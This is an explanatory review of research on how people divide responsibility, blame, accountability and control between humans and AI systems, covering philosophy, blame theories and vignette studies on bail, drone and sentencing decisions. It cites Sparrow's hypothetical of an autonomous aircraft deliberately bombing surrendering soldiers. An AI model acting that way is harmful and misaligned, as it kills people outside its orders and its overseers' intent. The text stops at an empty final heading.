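# How people divide responsibility between humans and AI systems: responsibility, accountability and control as separate judgements

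## What responsibility, accountability and control each ask

Research on how people divide responsibility between humans and AI systems belongs mostly to moral psychology and human–computer interaction, and draws heavily on philosophy and law. Researchers usually write a short case in which somebody relies on an AI system and harm follows, give it to a few hundred people, and ask how responsible the human and the AI are. But "responsible" has several meanings, and a person can rate someone high on one and low on another without contradiction.

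### One refusal, five questions

In an invented case, a woman applies to a city office for a housing benefit. The office uses an AI system that reads every application and recommends approval or refusal. The system misreads her pay slips, counts a one-off payment as monthly income and recommends refusal. A clerk with sixty files to finish that day reads the recommendation and confirms it without opening the pay slips. The woman was entitled to the benefit, and she loses her flat without it.

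The AI system caused the refusal by misreading the slips, and so did the clerk, since no letter would have gone out without her click. Many people would blame the clerk, who could have looked, while others would blame the manager who set a quota of sixty files a day. It was the clerk's job to check each recommendation against the file. Under the office's rules, the head of the office must answer for the refusal by explaining it to a tribunal and paying the woman back, despite never having seen the application. As the story stands, the clerk could have stopped the refusal. If the software let only a supervisor overrule a recommendation, checking the file would still be the clerk's job and her click would still send the letter, but the supervisor would have the power to stop it, and blaming the clerk would start to seem harsh.

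Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome, whether or not the contributor deserves blame. Moral responsibility means deserving blame or praise for what one did. Practical responsibility means having the task, the authority, the ability or the duty to see that something gets done. Accountability means having to answer for a decision and bear consequences such as sanctions or compensation. Answerability is the part of accountability that requires justifying the decision. Control is the actual ability to influence, correct or stop a decision. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) divides responsibility more finely, into eight meanings.

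Philosophers made most of these distinctions long before anyone worried about AI. Tognazzini (2013), in *Responsibility*, gives the example of a party guest who knocks over an expensive vase. The guest is part of the causal explanation whatever else is true of him. But a host who angrily asks who is responsible wants to know whose fault it is, and perhaps who should pay for it. If the guest bumped the vase out of malice, a court may make him pay and the other guests may resent him, which are separate responses.

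A person can cause something without being at all to blame for it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. A person can also be accountable without being to blame. Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, mentions a food plant manager who is legally liable for tainted meat even though he followed every safety precaution. The head of the benefits office is in much the same position.

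### What different authors mean by accountability

"Accountability" is the word that causes the most confusion, because two academic traditions use it for different things.

One tradition goes back to the philosopher Gary Watson, who in 1996 distinguished two "faces" of responsibility. An action is attributable to a person when it expresses what that person values and stands for. A person is accountable for it, in Watson's sense, when it is fair to respond with blame or sanctions. His example, as Tognazzini retells it, is a vicious criminal who was abused as a child. The man's cruelty is attributable to him because it expresses what he values. But people hesitate to say he deserves full blame, because they think such a childhood would probably have ruined anyone. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argued that answerability is a distinct third conception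 of responsibility.

The other tradition comes from the study of government. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court or a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Under this definition, an actor can be accountable without deserving blame. The head of the benefits office is therefore accountable for the refusal in Bovens's sense, but probably not in Watson's, because he neither knew of the file nor took part in the decision. The definition of accountability given above, having to answer and to bear consequences, is close to Bovens's.

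Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, gives cases in which the questions get different answers. A manager may take the blame for a decision an employee made. Someone who relied on an opaque AI system may be unable to justify the result but still deserve blame for relying on the system carelessly. Zeiser is most interested in a further question, whose decision it really was. He imagines a recruiter who follows an AI system's ranking of applicants without understanding how the system weighs factors such as experience and diversity against each other. She makes the final choice, but it reflects values she never endorsed, and in that sense it is less her own. The same is partly true of the clerk's refusal.

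Researchers who study the same thing often label it differently. Lima and colleagues point out that what Shoemaker calls answerability appears in another author's work as "responsibility-as-accountability". Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, gave up on the word "responsibility" and called it "a hopelessly equivocal concept". Earlier experiments had not kept it separate from blame. One defined moral responsibility as the extent to which someone is worthy of blame, another defined blame as the extent to which someone should bear moral responsibility, and a third used questions about responsibility to measure blame. According to Malle and colleagues, ratings of responsibility also change less than ratings of blame when researchers vary what the agent intended, could foresee or had good reason to do. Someone who harms an attacker in self-defence is "responsible" for the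 injury but may deserve no blame. Two studies with the same story can therefore disagree because one asked about blame and the other about responsibility.

### Control, knowledge and the responsibility gap

Control is one of the judgements people make about a failed decision. On most accounts it is also a precondition of blame, which is one reason ratings of control and blame so often rise and fall together. Philosophers usually hold that agents are morally responsible for an action only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about what they were doing and its possible consequences (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, 2018). The idea goes back to Aristotle. Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, illustrate it with a driver whose car loses a wheel. If she drives carefully, has the car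 checked regularly and could not have foreseen the fault, she is blameless for the damage.

Philosophers disagree about how closely blame is tied to control. Harry Frankfurt described a man, Jones, who does something for his own reasons while another man, Black, stands ready to make him do it if he wavers. Jones never wavers, so Black never steps in. Jones seems responsible even though he could not have done otherwise. Critics reply that Black would have to know in advance what Jones will do, and that it is hard to explain how he could know without assuming either that Jones's choice was already fixed or that Jones could still have done otherwise. If Frankfurt is right, a clerk who knowingly confirms a wrong refusal deserves blame even if the software would have sent the refusal letter whatever she pressed.

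AI systems make both conditions harder to meet. Autonomy, an agent's freedom to choose its own goals or means without direction from others, weakens human control. Continued learning and opaque workings weaken foreseeability, the extent to which someone could have expected the outcome. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that the makers and operators of learning machines are in principle unable to predict what the machines will do, and so cannot fairly bear responsibility for it. Society would have to either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or live with a responsibility gap, a situation in which an AI system causes harm and it would be unfair to hold any human responsible.

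Robert Sparrow gave the argument its best-known example three years later. An autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has reasons for doing so, but none that could justify the act. Sparrow holds that blaming the programmer or the commanding officer would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. He also holds that blaming the machine makes no sense, because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment and a machine cannot suffer. He concludes that armies should not have such weapons, since a just war requires someone to bear responsibility for the killing. Kneer and Christen reduce the general argument to two premises: self-learning autonomous systems cannot bear moral responsibility, and in some situations it would be unjust to hold any human morally responsible for what these systems do. It follows that in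 those situations nobody can justly be held responsible.

Most replies dispute the premise about humans. Sven Nyholm argues that people who use autonomous systems act as their supervisors, and a supervisor can be at fault. A more practical reply is that ordinary standards of negligence already cover most cases. Negligence depends on whether a reasonable person in that position would have foreseen the harm and taken more care, even if the person involved did not predict it. The benefits office could not know that the system would misread this woman's pay slips, but it could easily know that the system would misread somebody's, and that clerks with sixty files a day would miss the error. The law is also reluctant to excuse people who give up control and then plead that they had none. Alicke cites the American Model Penal Code, which denies the defence of duress to anyone who recklessly got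 into a situation where duress was likely. An office that hands its decisions to a system it cannot control seems rather similar.

This reply narrows the gap but doesn't close it. It works well for systems that advise a human who then signs off on the decision. It doesn't cover harms that no reasonable person would have foreseen and that happen even though everyone took proper care. How many of these there will be is an open question. Some authors accept that such cases will occur and think the technology's benefits outweigh them in certain fields.

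The debate concerns who ought to bear responsibility, which is a separate question from how people actually judge it. John Danaher raised a further worry about people's judgements. If people want somebody to punish whenever an agent causes harm, and no suitable person exists, they may pick an unsuitable one. Whether people react this way depends on how they arrive at blame.

### Two theories of how people arrive at blame

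The psychologist Mark Alicke's culpable control model starts from three elements of any harmful event: what was in the agent's mind, what the agent did, and what resulted. Each pair of elements corresponds to a kind of personal control.

- Between mind and behaviour lies volitional behaviour control. Did the clerk act on purpose and freely? She meant to click, though the pile of files limited her freedom to do anything slower.
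- Between behaviour and consequence lies causal control. How much did her click contribute, and would the woman have lost her benefit anyway?
- Between mind and consequence lies volitional outcome control. Did the clerk want or expect a wrong refusal? She did neither, but observers may still hold it against her if they think she should have expected one.

All of these come in degrees. On causal control, Alicke discusses an experiment by Wells and Gavanski in which a man orders dinner for his employee, who dies of an allergic reaction to wine in the dish. Participants gave his choice more causal weight when the other dish he had considered contained no wine than when both dishes did. He behaved the same way in both versions, but only in the first would choosing the other dish have saved her. Whether a different choice would have prevented the harm also matters when a story gives a human the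 power to overrule an AI system.

Alicke's distinctive claim is that observers also react quickly and emotionally to the event and the people in it, before they have weighed the evidence. In his account, a negative reaction leads to "blame validation", in which observers exaggerate how much control the disliked person had, accept weaker evidence than they otherwise would, or look for facts that support the blame. An observer who dislikes lazy officials may conclude that the clerk had plenty of time. Her high score for control is then partly a result of the blame, and it would be a mistake to treat it as the cause.

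Malle and colleagues propose a more orderly process, the path model of blame. It runs as follows.

1. An observer notices an event that violates a norm. Here, a woman with a right to a benefit did not get it.
2. The observer asks whether an agent caused it. If no agent did, there may be anger or sadness, but there is nobody to blame.
3. If an agent did, the observer asks whether the agent brought the event about intentionally.
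4. If it was intentional, the observer considers the agent's reasons. Good reasons reduce blame, sometimes almost to nothing, and bad ones leave it at its highest.
5. If it was unintentional, the observer asks whether the agent should have prevented the event (obligation) and whether the agent could have (capacity). Capacity includes being able to foresee the event as well as being physically able to stop it.

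The clerk's case falls under the unintentional branch. Her obligation is clear from her job, so her blame depends almost entirely on her capacity, meaning whether the pay slips were available to her, whether she had time to open them, and whether the software would have let her say no. In the terms used earlier, blame in this model depends on causal responsibility, practical responsibility and control, so the model helps explain why changing one fact in a story should change some ratings but not others.

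Most of the evidence for this order comes from the laboratory that proposed it. In one kind of experiment, participants read about bad events and could ask any questions before deciding who was to blame. They asked mainly about causes first, then about intention once they knew an agent was involved, and then about reasons if the act was intentional. If the event was unintentional, they often asked about prevention, but they also asked about background details and other people's involvement, so the last step is less tidy than in the diagram. In another experiment, participants could accept or decline pieces of information, and the same order appeared even when they had only two seconds to choose. A third experiment began with sentences such as "Eric broke Monica's arm", which most readers take for an accident, and then gave participants new information. They revised their blame more slowly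 when the information gave Eric a reason, which moved him to the intentional branch, than when it concerned whether he could have prevented the injury.

The two theories agree on most of the factors in blame but differ on how often the desire to blame comes first. Malle and colleagues allow for emotion and motivated reasoning, but they doubt that worse outcomes by themselves distort blame, because early findings of that kind proved hard to replicate. In research on AI, if participants rate both control and blame after reading one story, a correlation between the two ratings fits either theory. Researchers learn more by changing how much control the human has in the story and measuring how blame changes.

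Neither theory was originally about machines. In the path model, an agent qualifies for blame only if it can understand norms and adjust its behaviour to them. A participant who thinks an AI system cannot do this should therefore not blame it, however much it contributed to the outcome.

### How the experiments ask

Nearly all the evidence comes from vignettes, short written cases that participants read and judge. Vignettes let researchers change a single fact and keep everything else the same. But participants judge people they will never meet, in a few minutes and with nothing at stake, so the results reflect opinions and are weak evidence of what a tribunal or an angry applicant would do. When these studies measure control, they measure perceived control, which is how much control participants believe an agent had.

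Researchers can compare answers in two ways. In a between-participants comparison, each person reads one randomly assigned version of the story. Participants don't see what the researchers changed, so they can't adjust their answers to it, but the groups have to be large enough to even out differences in how people use the rating scale. In a within-participants comparison, the same person judges several agents or several stories. This takes fewer people, but participants can see the contrast and may give it more weight than they otherwise would. Many studies combine the two. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave different groups stories in which an AI system had more or less freedom, and had every participant judge both the system and its human user. Participants gave each agent separate scores from 0 to 100 for causality,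 blame and foreseeability.

Those ratings are separate, so all the scores can be high or low together. On a divided scale, participants instead share out a fixed total, say 100 points, so giving more to one agent leaves less for the others. The same opinion can look quite different in the two formats. The numbers below are invented, on the assumption that a participant divides the 100 points in proportion to their separate ratings.

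| What the participant thinks | Clerk, rated separately | AI, rated separately | Clerk's share of 100 | AI's share of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI only sorted the files, and the clerk was careless | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| The AI recommended refusal, and the clerk was just as careless | 80 | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| Nobody could have spotted the error | 20 | 20 | 50 | 50 |

The participant's opinion of the clerk is the same in the first and second rows, but the clerk's share on the divided scale falls from 80 to 50. A researcher could wrongly conclude from this that AI advice makes people blame clerks less. The second and third rows show opposite opinions, that both parties are to blame and that neither is much to blame, yet the divided scale gives the same result for both. The scale cannot show a responsibility gap, because participants must assign all 100 points. It does suit questions where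 the total is fixed, such as how two parties should split a compensation bill.

Kneer and Christen's experiment on Sparrow's bombing case depends on this point. They recruited 398 people in the United States, Japan and Germany and kept 307 after excluding those who failed an attention test, answered too fast or were not native speakers. In the story, a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but the pilot bombs surrendering soldiers instead. For some participants the pilot was an experienced human, and for the others it was an autonomous AI system. Everyone rated the pilot and the general separately from 1 to 7, first for causal and then for moral responsibility, partly so that they would distinguish the two kinds of responsibility.

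Participants gave the AI pilot less moral responsibility than the human pilot, by 0.89 standard deviations, but the AI's average was still above the midpoint of the scale. Many people evidently do not share the philosophers' view that blaming a machine makes no sense. The general got more moral responsibility when he had sent the AI than when he had sent the human, by 0.65 standard deviations. The abstract's claim that people partly excuse humans who work with such systems is true only if one compares the general who sent the AI with the human pilot in the other story. The combined average for the pilot and the general was about the same in both versions and well above the midpoint. Participants therefore saw no gap in responsibility, and the general's higher rating largely made up for the AI pilot's lower one. If participants had instead divided a fixed total between the pilot and the general,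 the average would have been the same in both versions whatever they thought.

On a divided scale, each party's share also depends on how many parties are listed. If the software's vendor is added to the benefits case, and a participant thinks the clerk, the AI and the vendor each deserve 80, the clerk's share drops from 50 to 33 even though the participant's opinion of her hasn't changed. With separate ratings her score stays at 80, and a drop after the vendor was added would mean that people had changed their minds about her.

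## Bail decisions: eight meanings of responsibility rated one by one

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial or has to wait in jail. In some courts the judge also sees a score from COMPAS, a computer program that rates from 1 to 10 how likely the defendant is to commit another crime or miss the court date. The judge may release someone who then commits a crime, or detain someone who was harmless. Lima and colleagues used this setting in 2021 for two experiments in which people rated eight meanings of responsibility one by one, for humans and for AI programs doing the same job.

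### Real defendants, invented advisers

The cases came from records that the news organisation ProPublica released on 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom COMPAS scored in 2013 and 2014. Lima and colleagues drew 100 defendants at random, balanced by score and by whether they reoffended. They turned scores of 1 to 5 into "grant bail" and scores of 6 to 10 into "deny bail". Each vignette listed the defendant's age, sex, charge and criminal record, followed by the decision and whether the defendant committed a new crime within two years.

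In Study 1, an early-career judge decided on bail with advice from either an AI program or another human judge, and always followed the advice. Participants rated the adviser. In Study 2, the court alternated between human judges and an AI program, each deciding without an adviser, and participants rated whichever had made the decision. At the time, no real court let an AI program decide on bail by itself.

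Every participant read eight vignettes, one for each combination of human or AI, bail granted or denied, and new crime or none. After Lima and colleagues removed people who failed an attention check, 200 remained in Study 1 and 194 in Study 2. All lived in the United States and came from Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants. They were younger, better educated and much more liberal than the country as a whole (almost 60% called themselves liberal, compared with a third of Americans).

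After each vignette, participants rated a set of statements from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). The statements were about preventing further crimes for some participants and about protecting the defendant's rights for the others. The table gives the version about crimes. The two columns on the right show how much higher the human scored than the AI program, and "n.s." marks differences that were not statistically significant.

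| Meaning | Statement about the AI program | Advisers (Study 1) | Decision-makers (Study 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | It "should ensure that no further offense is committed" | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Task | It is its "task to prevent further offenses" | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Authority | It "has the authority to prevent further offenses" | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Power | It "has the skills needed to prevent further offenses" | 0.65 | 0.80 |
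| Answerability | It "should justify their advice" | 0.17 | −0.02 (n.s.) |
| Cause | Its "decision led to the occurrence of the reoffense" | 0.12 (n.s.) | 0.09 (n.s.) |
| Blame | It "should be blamed for the failure to prevent the reoffense" | 0.11 (n.s.) | 0.03 (n.s.) |
| Praise | It "should be praised for the prevention of the reoffense" | 0.13 (n.s.) | 0.46 |
| Liability | It "should compensate those harmed by the reoffense" | 0.12 (n.s.) | −0.05 (n.s.) |

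There are nine rows because Lima and colleagues count blame and praise as one meaning. A participant saw either the blame statement or the praise statement, depending on the decision and on whether the defendant reoffended.

Obligation, task, authority and power together make up practical responsibility. Someone with a task has to do it personally, while someone with an obligation has to make sure it gets done, perhaps by supervising others. Accountability is split into answerability and liability, and liability here means paying compensation. None of the statements measures control. Authority comes closest, but a judge can have the authority to prevent crimes in general without having had any way to stop this particular crime.

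### Which ratings went together

Lima and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation between each pair of ratings, which is high when cases that rank high on one statement also tend to rank high on the other. The four ratings of practical responsibility correlated with one another and formed one group. Cause, blame, praise and liability formed another, and answerability belonged to neither. The division makes sense because practical responsibility concerns the job, which is the same however the case ends, while cause, blame, praise and liability concern the decision's outcome.

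This is a good reason to ask about practical responsibility and blame in separate questions, but it is much weaker evidence that people have two distinct concepts, let alone eight. Lima and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, since they found the groups by looking at the correlations rather than testing a grouping they had predicted. They also used only one statement per meaning. If answerability correlates weakly with everything else, people may treat it as a separate matter, or they may have read "should justify their advice" in different ways. A strong correlation is also ambiguous. Ratings of blame and cause could correlate because participants don't distinguish the two, or because they decide who caused the harm before they decide whom to blame, as in the path model of blame. A proper test would need several statements for each meaning and a new group of participants, to see whether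 statements about the same meaning correlate more strongly than statements about different ones.

The wording of the statements may also have helped produce the two groups. The statements about task, authority and power describe an ongoing fact about the adviser or judge, while most of the others mention the reoffence or the violation of rights. If participants paid attention to that difference, their ratings would have formed two groups even if they had no settled views about kinds of responsibility.

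The vignettes provide better evidence because Lima and colleagues varied the facts and could see which ratings changed. Advisers who recommended bail rather than jail were rated 1.0 points higher for cause and 0.9 higher for blame in Study 1, and 1.2 and 1.1 points higher in Study 2. Ratings of task, authority, power and obligation changed by 0.2 points at most. Replacing the human with an AI program lowered all of these four ratings of practical responsibility but barely changed those for cause, blame and liability. The recommendation and the identity of the adviser therefore affected different sets of judgements, which would be hard to explain if participants were answering a single question about responsibility.

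Praise doesn't fit this pattern well. The recommendation did not significantly affect praise, and in Study 2 praise depended on whether the decision-maker was human. Given these results, grouping praise with blame looks doubtful.

Participants who read statements about the defendant's rights gave higher ratings on nearly every meaning of responsibility than those who read about preventing crime, by about one point for both authority and cause in Study 2. Lima and colleagues suspect that control explains this. A judge who jails someone affects that person's rights directly, but whether a released defendant commits a crime also depends on the police and above all on the defendant. This is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the results and hadn't asked participants how much control they believed the judge had. If it is right, perceived control affects both practical responsibility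 and blame.

Averaged across all nine ratings, the difference between human and AI is about 0.3 points in both studies, but the difference is large for authority and almost zero for blame.

### Judges and programs compared

The largest differences between humans and AI were in authority and skill. The gap in authority is unsurprising in Study 1, where the AI program only gave advice. But it was just as large in Study 2, where the court had handed the whole decision to the program. Participants apparently didn't think that letting a program decide gives it a judge's authority.

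Participants blamed AI programs about as much as they blamed humans. This finding attracted more attention, but it needs two qualifications. First, Lima and colleagues found no significant difference in blame, which doesn't show that blame was equal. The estimated differences are at most about a tenth of a point, so a large gap is unlikely. But participants saw the blame statement in only some of the vignettes, so the estimate is less precise than the one for authority.

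A more important qualification is that blame and liability got the lowest ratings of all, and on average participants leaned towards disagreeing that anyone should be blamed. Humans and AI programs were therefore alike in getting little blame. A difference might well appear in cases that make people angrier. Lima and colleagues suggest testing life-and-death cases such as self-driving cars and medical advice.

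Even so, the result fits poorly with the path model, which holds that agents with less duty and less ability to prevent a harm deserve less blame for it. Participants thought the AI had less of both than humans did, yet they blamed it no less. Lima and colleagues point out that participants saw humans and AI as similar causes of the outcome. That explains why participants blamed the AI at all, but not why they didn't blame it less, given its lower ratings for obligation and skill.

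Participants rated the two parts of accountability, justification and compensation, very differently. They agreed more strongly that the adviser or decision-maker should justify the decision than with any other statement. They expected almost as much justification from an AI adviser as from a human one, and just as much from an AI decision-maker as from a human one. But they mostly rejected the idea that the adviser or decision-maker, human or AI, should compensate anyone. Lima and colleagues suggest that people may think the court or the government should pay, or may not expect compensation at all, given that at least 21 US states paid nothing to people who had been wrongly convicted. If participants were asked only "how accountable is the AI program?", their answers would fall somewhere between these extremes, depending on which part of accountability they had in mind.

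Lima and colleagues take the high ratings for answerability as support for building AI systems that can explain themselves. People do seem to want reasons, but "should justify" may mean different things for human and AI advisers. A judge who justifies a decision gives reasons to somebody who can criticise or overturn it. A program can print the three factors behind its score, but someone else still has to defend using it. The statement doesn't specify who is owed the justification, or what happens if it is a bad one.

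Human decision-makers also got almost half a point more praise than AI ones, although human and AI advisers got about the same amount. Lima and colleagues suggest that people praise to encourage good behaviour and see little point in encouraging a program. The same reasoning would seem to apply to blame, but they argue, without testing it in the experiments, that the urge to blame somebody for harm is strong enough to override it.

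### The judge who followed the advice

Study 1 comes closest to how courts use COMPAS, but participants rated only the adviser on each statement, never the judge who made the decision. Their ratings of the AI program could be the same whether they thought the judge was fully to blame or only slightly. The study therefore compares an AI adviser with a human adviser, but it can't show how people divide responsibility between a human and the AI system that advised them. In the housing benefit case, it would be like asking how much to blame the software, then how much to blame a colleague who had given the same bad advice, without asking about the clerk.

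The judge also never disagreed with the adviser. A judge who overrules good advice or accepts obviously wrong advice might receive blame that would otherwise go to the adviser. Lima and colleagues list this as a question for later work.

The differences between humans and AI were similar across the two studies, whether the AI advised or decided, apart from praise and the small difference in answerability. But the studies had different participants, and Study 2 removed the human judge entirely, so the AI's role was not the only thing that changed.

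### Advising and deciding in a drone simulation

Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022), in *Capable but Amoral?*, varied the role within a single experiment and got a different result for AI. They had 428 people play a drone operator in a computer simulation. In one version, the operator chose where to shoot down a terrorist drone carrying a bomb towards a football stadium. Shooting it down in one place might carry an 83% chance of killing 34 people, and in another a 51% chance of killing 87. In the other version, the operator chose where to deliver gas masks as toxic gas spread from a chemical factory. Each participant made four decisions with a human expert and four with an AI expert whose suggestions were equally good. For some participants, the expert only advised. For the others, the expert chose and the participant could veto the choice, with 30 seconds for each decision.

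After each set of four decisions, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they held each party "morally responsible for the collateral damage". The human expert averaged 4.39 and the AI expert 2.64, a difference of one standard deviation. The AI's programmer averaged 3.69 and its seller 3.81. Participants held themselves about equally responsible whether they worked with the human or the AI expert.

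Whether the expert advised or decided made no significant difference to the ratings of the human expert, the AI or the participants themselves. The programmer's rating differed significantly between the two roles, but the reported averages are 3.69 and 3.70, so the effect hardly matters. We can't conclude from these results that people don't care how much freedom an AI system has, because participants had the last word in both versions and the instructions told them that they were ultimately responsible. Tolmeijer and colleagues acknowledge that the change was subtle and expect that removing the human could have a larger effect.

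The AI got much less responsibility than the human here, although the bail experiments found almost no difference in blame. Several explanations are possible, but the data are not enough to choose between them.

- The questions differ. "Morally responsible" may bring to mind whether something is a moral agent at all, more than "should be blamed" does.
- People die in the drone simulation, and the ratings for the human expert were above the middle of the scale. With so little blame in the bail cases, there was less room for a difference.
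- Participants in the simulation were judging an expert they had just worked with, for damage they had helped to cause. In the bail experiments they were onlookers.
- When the expert was an AI, participants also rated its programmer and its seller. When the expert was human, they rated only the expert and themselves. Seeing the programmer on the list may have reminded people that somebody had built the system.

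Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that part of the responsibility shifts from the AI to the programmer and the seller. But they didn't ask about anyone behind the human expert, such as a trainer or a commanding officer, who might have been rated just as highly. The ratings were also separate, so a high score for the programmer didn't have to lower the AI's.

Lack of ability can't explain the AI's low rating. On a questionnaire about trust, participants judged the AI more capable than the human expert (5.66 against 5.15) but less morally trustworthy (4.46 against 5.00). They were also much more likely to mark moral qualities such as sincerity and integrity as not applicable to the AI. In the bail experiments, by contrast, participants thought the AI was less skilled than humans but blamed it about as much. Together, the studies suggest that people's view of an AI system's ability is a poor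 predictor of how much they will blame it.

### Later evidence

Both studies predate ChatGPT, and nobody seems to have repeated either with a current AI system. COMPAS produces a score from a defendant's record and cannot discuss a case. The skill ratings are probably the most out of date, since people who now use AI systems at work may think such systems are more capable. There is less reason to expect the authority ratings to have changed, because authority depends more on law and custom.

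*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), by the same researchers, is the nearest thing to a follow-up. Its three studies, with 1,153 participants in total, were about an AI system that rejects a job applicant or tells an emergency patient to wait. Participants rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the system, its developer and the company or hospital using it deserved, and how responsible each was for making sure the decision was correct, which is close to obligation in the bail experiments. The AI again scored lower on obligation, with 3.26 in the first hospital study against 4.40 for the developer and 4.71 for the hospital. No human did the AI's job in these studies, so they can't confirm that people blame humans and AI equally.

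They do support treating obligation and blame as separate judgements. In that hospital study, the patient either received medication after an eight-hour wait or died of a heart attack. The death raised the hospital's blame from 4.40 to 5.16 but had no significant effect of its own on anyone's obligation. In the bail experiments, too, what happened in the case changed blame but not obligation.

Newer evidence is divided on whether AI systems get less blame than humans. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that people blamed whichever agent had violated a norm, regardless of whether it was a human or a machine. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, combined 12 studies and found that people attributed about half a standard deviation less responsibility to artificial agents than to humans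 who performed equally well. This average mixes credit with blame, and the participants either dealt with the agent themselves or imagined doing so. The difference was clear in online studies with imagined interactions but not significant in laboratory studies with real ones. The choice of comparison also matters. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) notes that studies of automated driving have found differences in both directions. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles of a human and an AI agent, in some versions whichever one carried out the crime got more blame.

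Part of the disagreement may come from averaging over people who hold opposite views. In their 2023 studies, Lima and colleagues asked participants to explain their ratings of the AI system and sorted 993 of the answers. In 417 of them, participants pointed to the machine's own part in the decision or explicitly blamed it, and these participants blamed the AI about as much as its developer and user. In 174 answers, participants rejected the idea of blaming a machine, and they gave it almost no blame. The AI's average rating therefore depends heavily on how many people in the sample hold each view, and perhaps on whether the wording of the question encourages one of them. The explanations are not independent evidence of what caused the ratings, though, because participants wrote them to justify scores they had just given.

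## Sentencing advice: can ratings tell control from responsibility?

The bail experiments did not measure how much control participants thought the judge had. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, asked 300 adults to rate both control and responsibility after reading about a legal recommendation that turned out badly. The more of the work an AI system had done, the less control and responsibility they gave the human reviewer. As Liu and Li acknowledge, the study can't show that participants held the reviewer less responsible because they thought the reviewer had less control. It also isn't obvious that the ratings of control and responsibility measure two different things.

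### Three versions of one bad recommendation

Each participant read one of three versions, so 100 people judged each. In all three, the recommendation gave too little weight to mitigating information (facts that support a lighter sentence), and the outcome was inappropriate. The versions differed in who did what.

- Low AI: the system searched for documents and organised information. The reviewer assessed the evidence and made the recommendation.
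- Moderate AI: the system produced a recommendation with reasons. The reviewer could inspect the evidence and revise or reject the recommendation.
- High AI: the system did most of the analysis. The reviewer mainly checked for obvious procedural errors and then confirmed.

Participants rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Five statements were about the reviewer's responsibility, five about the AI's responsibility and six about the reviewer's control. Another five were about "psychological ownership", which here means how far the decision seemed to be the reviewer's own. This is close to Zeiser's question of whose decision it really was.

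| Average rating | Low AI | Moderate AI | High AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's responsibility | 5.56 | 4.44 | 3.87 |
| AI's responsibility | 1.99 | 3.22 | 4.76 |
| The two responsibility ratings added together | 7.55 | 7.66 | 8.63 |
| Reviewer's control | 5.07 | 3.94 | 3.32 |
| Reviewer's ownership | 5.66 | 4.70 | 3.88 |

Participants rated the reviewer and the AI separately. Between the low and moderate versions, responsibility seemed to transfer from the reviewer to the AI, as the reviewer's rating fell by 1.12 points and the AI's rose by 1.23. Between the moderate and high versions, the AI's rating rose by 1.54 points but the reviewer's fell by only 0.57. Responsibility therefore shifted towards the AI, but participants were not dividing a fixed total. These comparisons are rough because the statements about the AI differed slightly from those about the reviewer.

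A divided scale would have hidden this. If participants had split 100 points in proportion to these averages, the reviewer's share would have fallen from 74 to 58 and then to 45. These two drops look almost equal, but in the reviewer's own rating the second drop was half the size of the first.

Individual participants don't seem to have traded the two off much either. The published averages and standard deviations imply a correlation of only about −.1 between the AI's and the reviewer's responsibility ratings among people who read the same version. The correlation across the whole sample was −.567, but nearly all of that comes from differences between versions. This evidence is only suggestive, because some people use the top of every scale and others the bottom, which could hide a real trade-off.

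The participants were 18 to 35 years old, mostly had a university education and all lived in one city. Liu and Li also dropped 18 of 318 records and can no longer tell why, or whether those people had already read a version. However, 18 records are too few to account for a gap of 1.69 points between the low and high versions.

### Why lost control may not explain the drop

The three versions differed in what the AI did, how much authority the reviewer had, and how many chances the reviewer had to step in. Any of these differences could have lowered the reviewer's rating. Participants may have thought that a reviewer who only confirms contributes less to the error, or has a narrower job, regardless of the reviewer's power to stop it.

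The moderate version complicates the control explanation. In that version, the reviewer could look at the evidence and reject the recommendation, and so could still prevent a bad outcome. Yet perceived control was 1.13 points lower than in the low version, a bigger drop than the 0.62 points between moderate and high. Participants apparently thought that someone who writes a recommendation has more control over it than someone who can veto it. If so, their idea of control was already close to authorship, and letting a reviewer override recommendations might restore less responsibility than a designer would hope.

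The wording of the control statements is a second problem. Participants rated whether the reviewer could inspect, correct or override the AI's work just after reading a vignette that gave the answer. A low score may therefore show only that a participant read the vignette properly. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers expected and answered accordingly.

Liu and Li ran a mediation analysis, which divides the difference in responsibility between two versions into parts that run through other ratings. The results depend heavily on whether perceived control or ownership is assumed to come first. Responsibility was 1.69 points lower in the high version than in the low one, and control was 1.75 points lower. Among people who read the same version and gave the same ownership rating, each extra point of control went with 0.298 points more responsibility. If perceived control comes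 first, the part that runs through control alone is based on the whole drop in control, and equals 1.75 × 0.298, or 0.52 points. If ownership comes first and shapes perceived control, ownership explains all but 0.565 points of the drop in control, and the part that runs through control alone shrinks to 0.17 points.

So control accounts for nearly a third of the effect under one assumption and a tenth under the other. Both models explain the same 53.7% of the variation in responsibility, so the data give no reason to prefer either. A third possibility is Alicke's blame validation, in which people's control ratings follow from the blame they assign.

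### One score for several judgements

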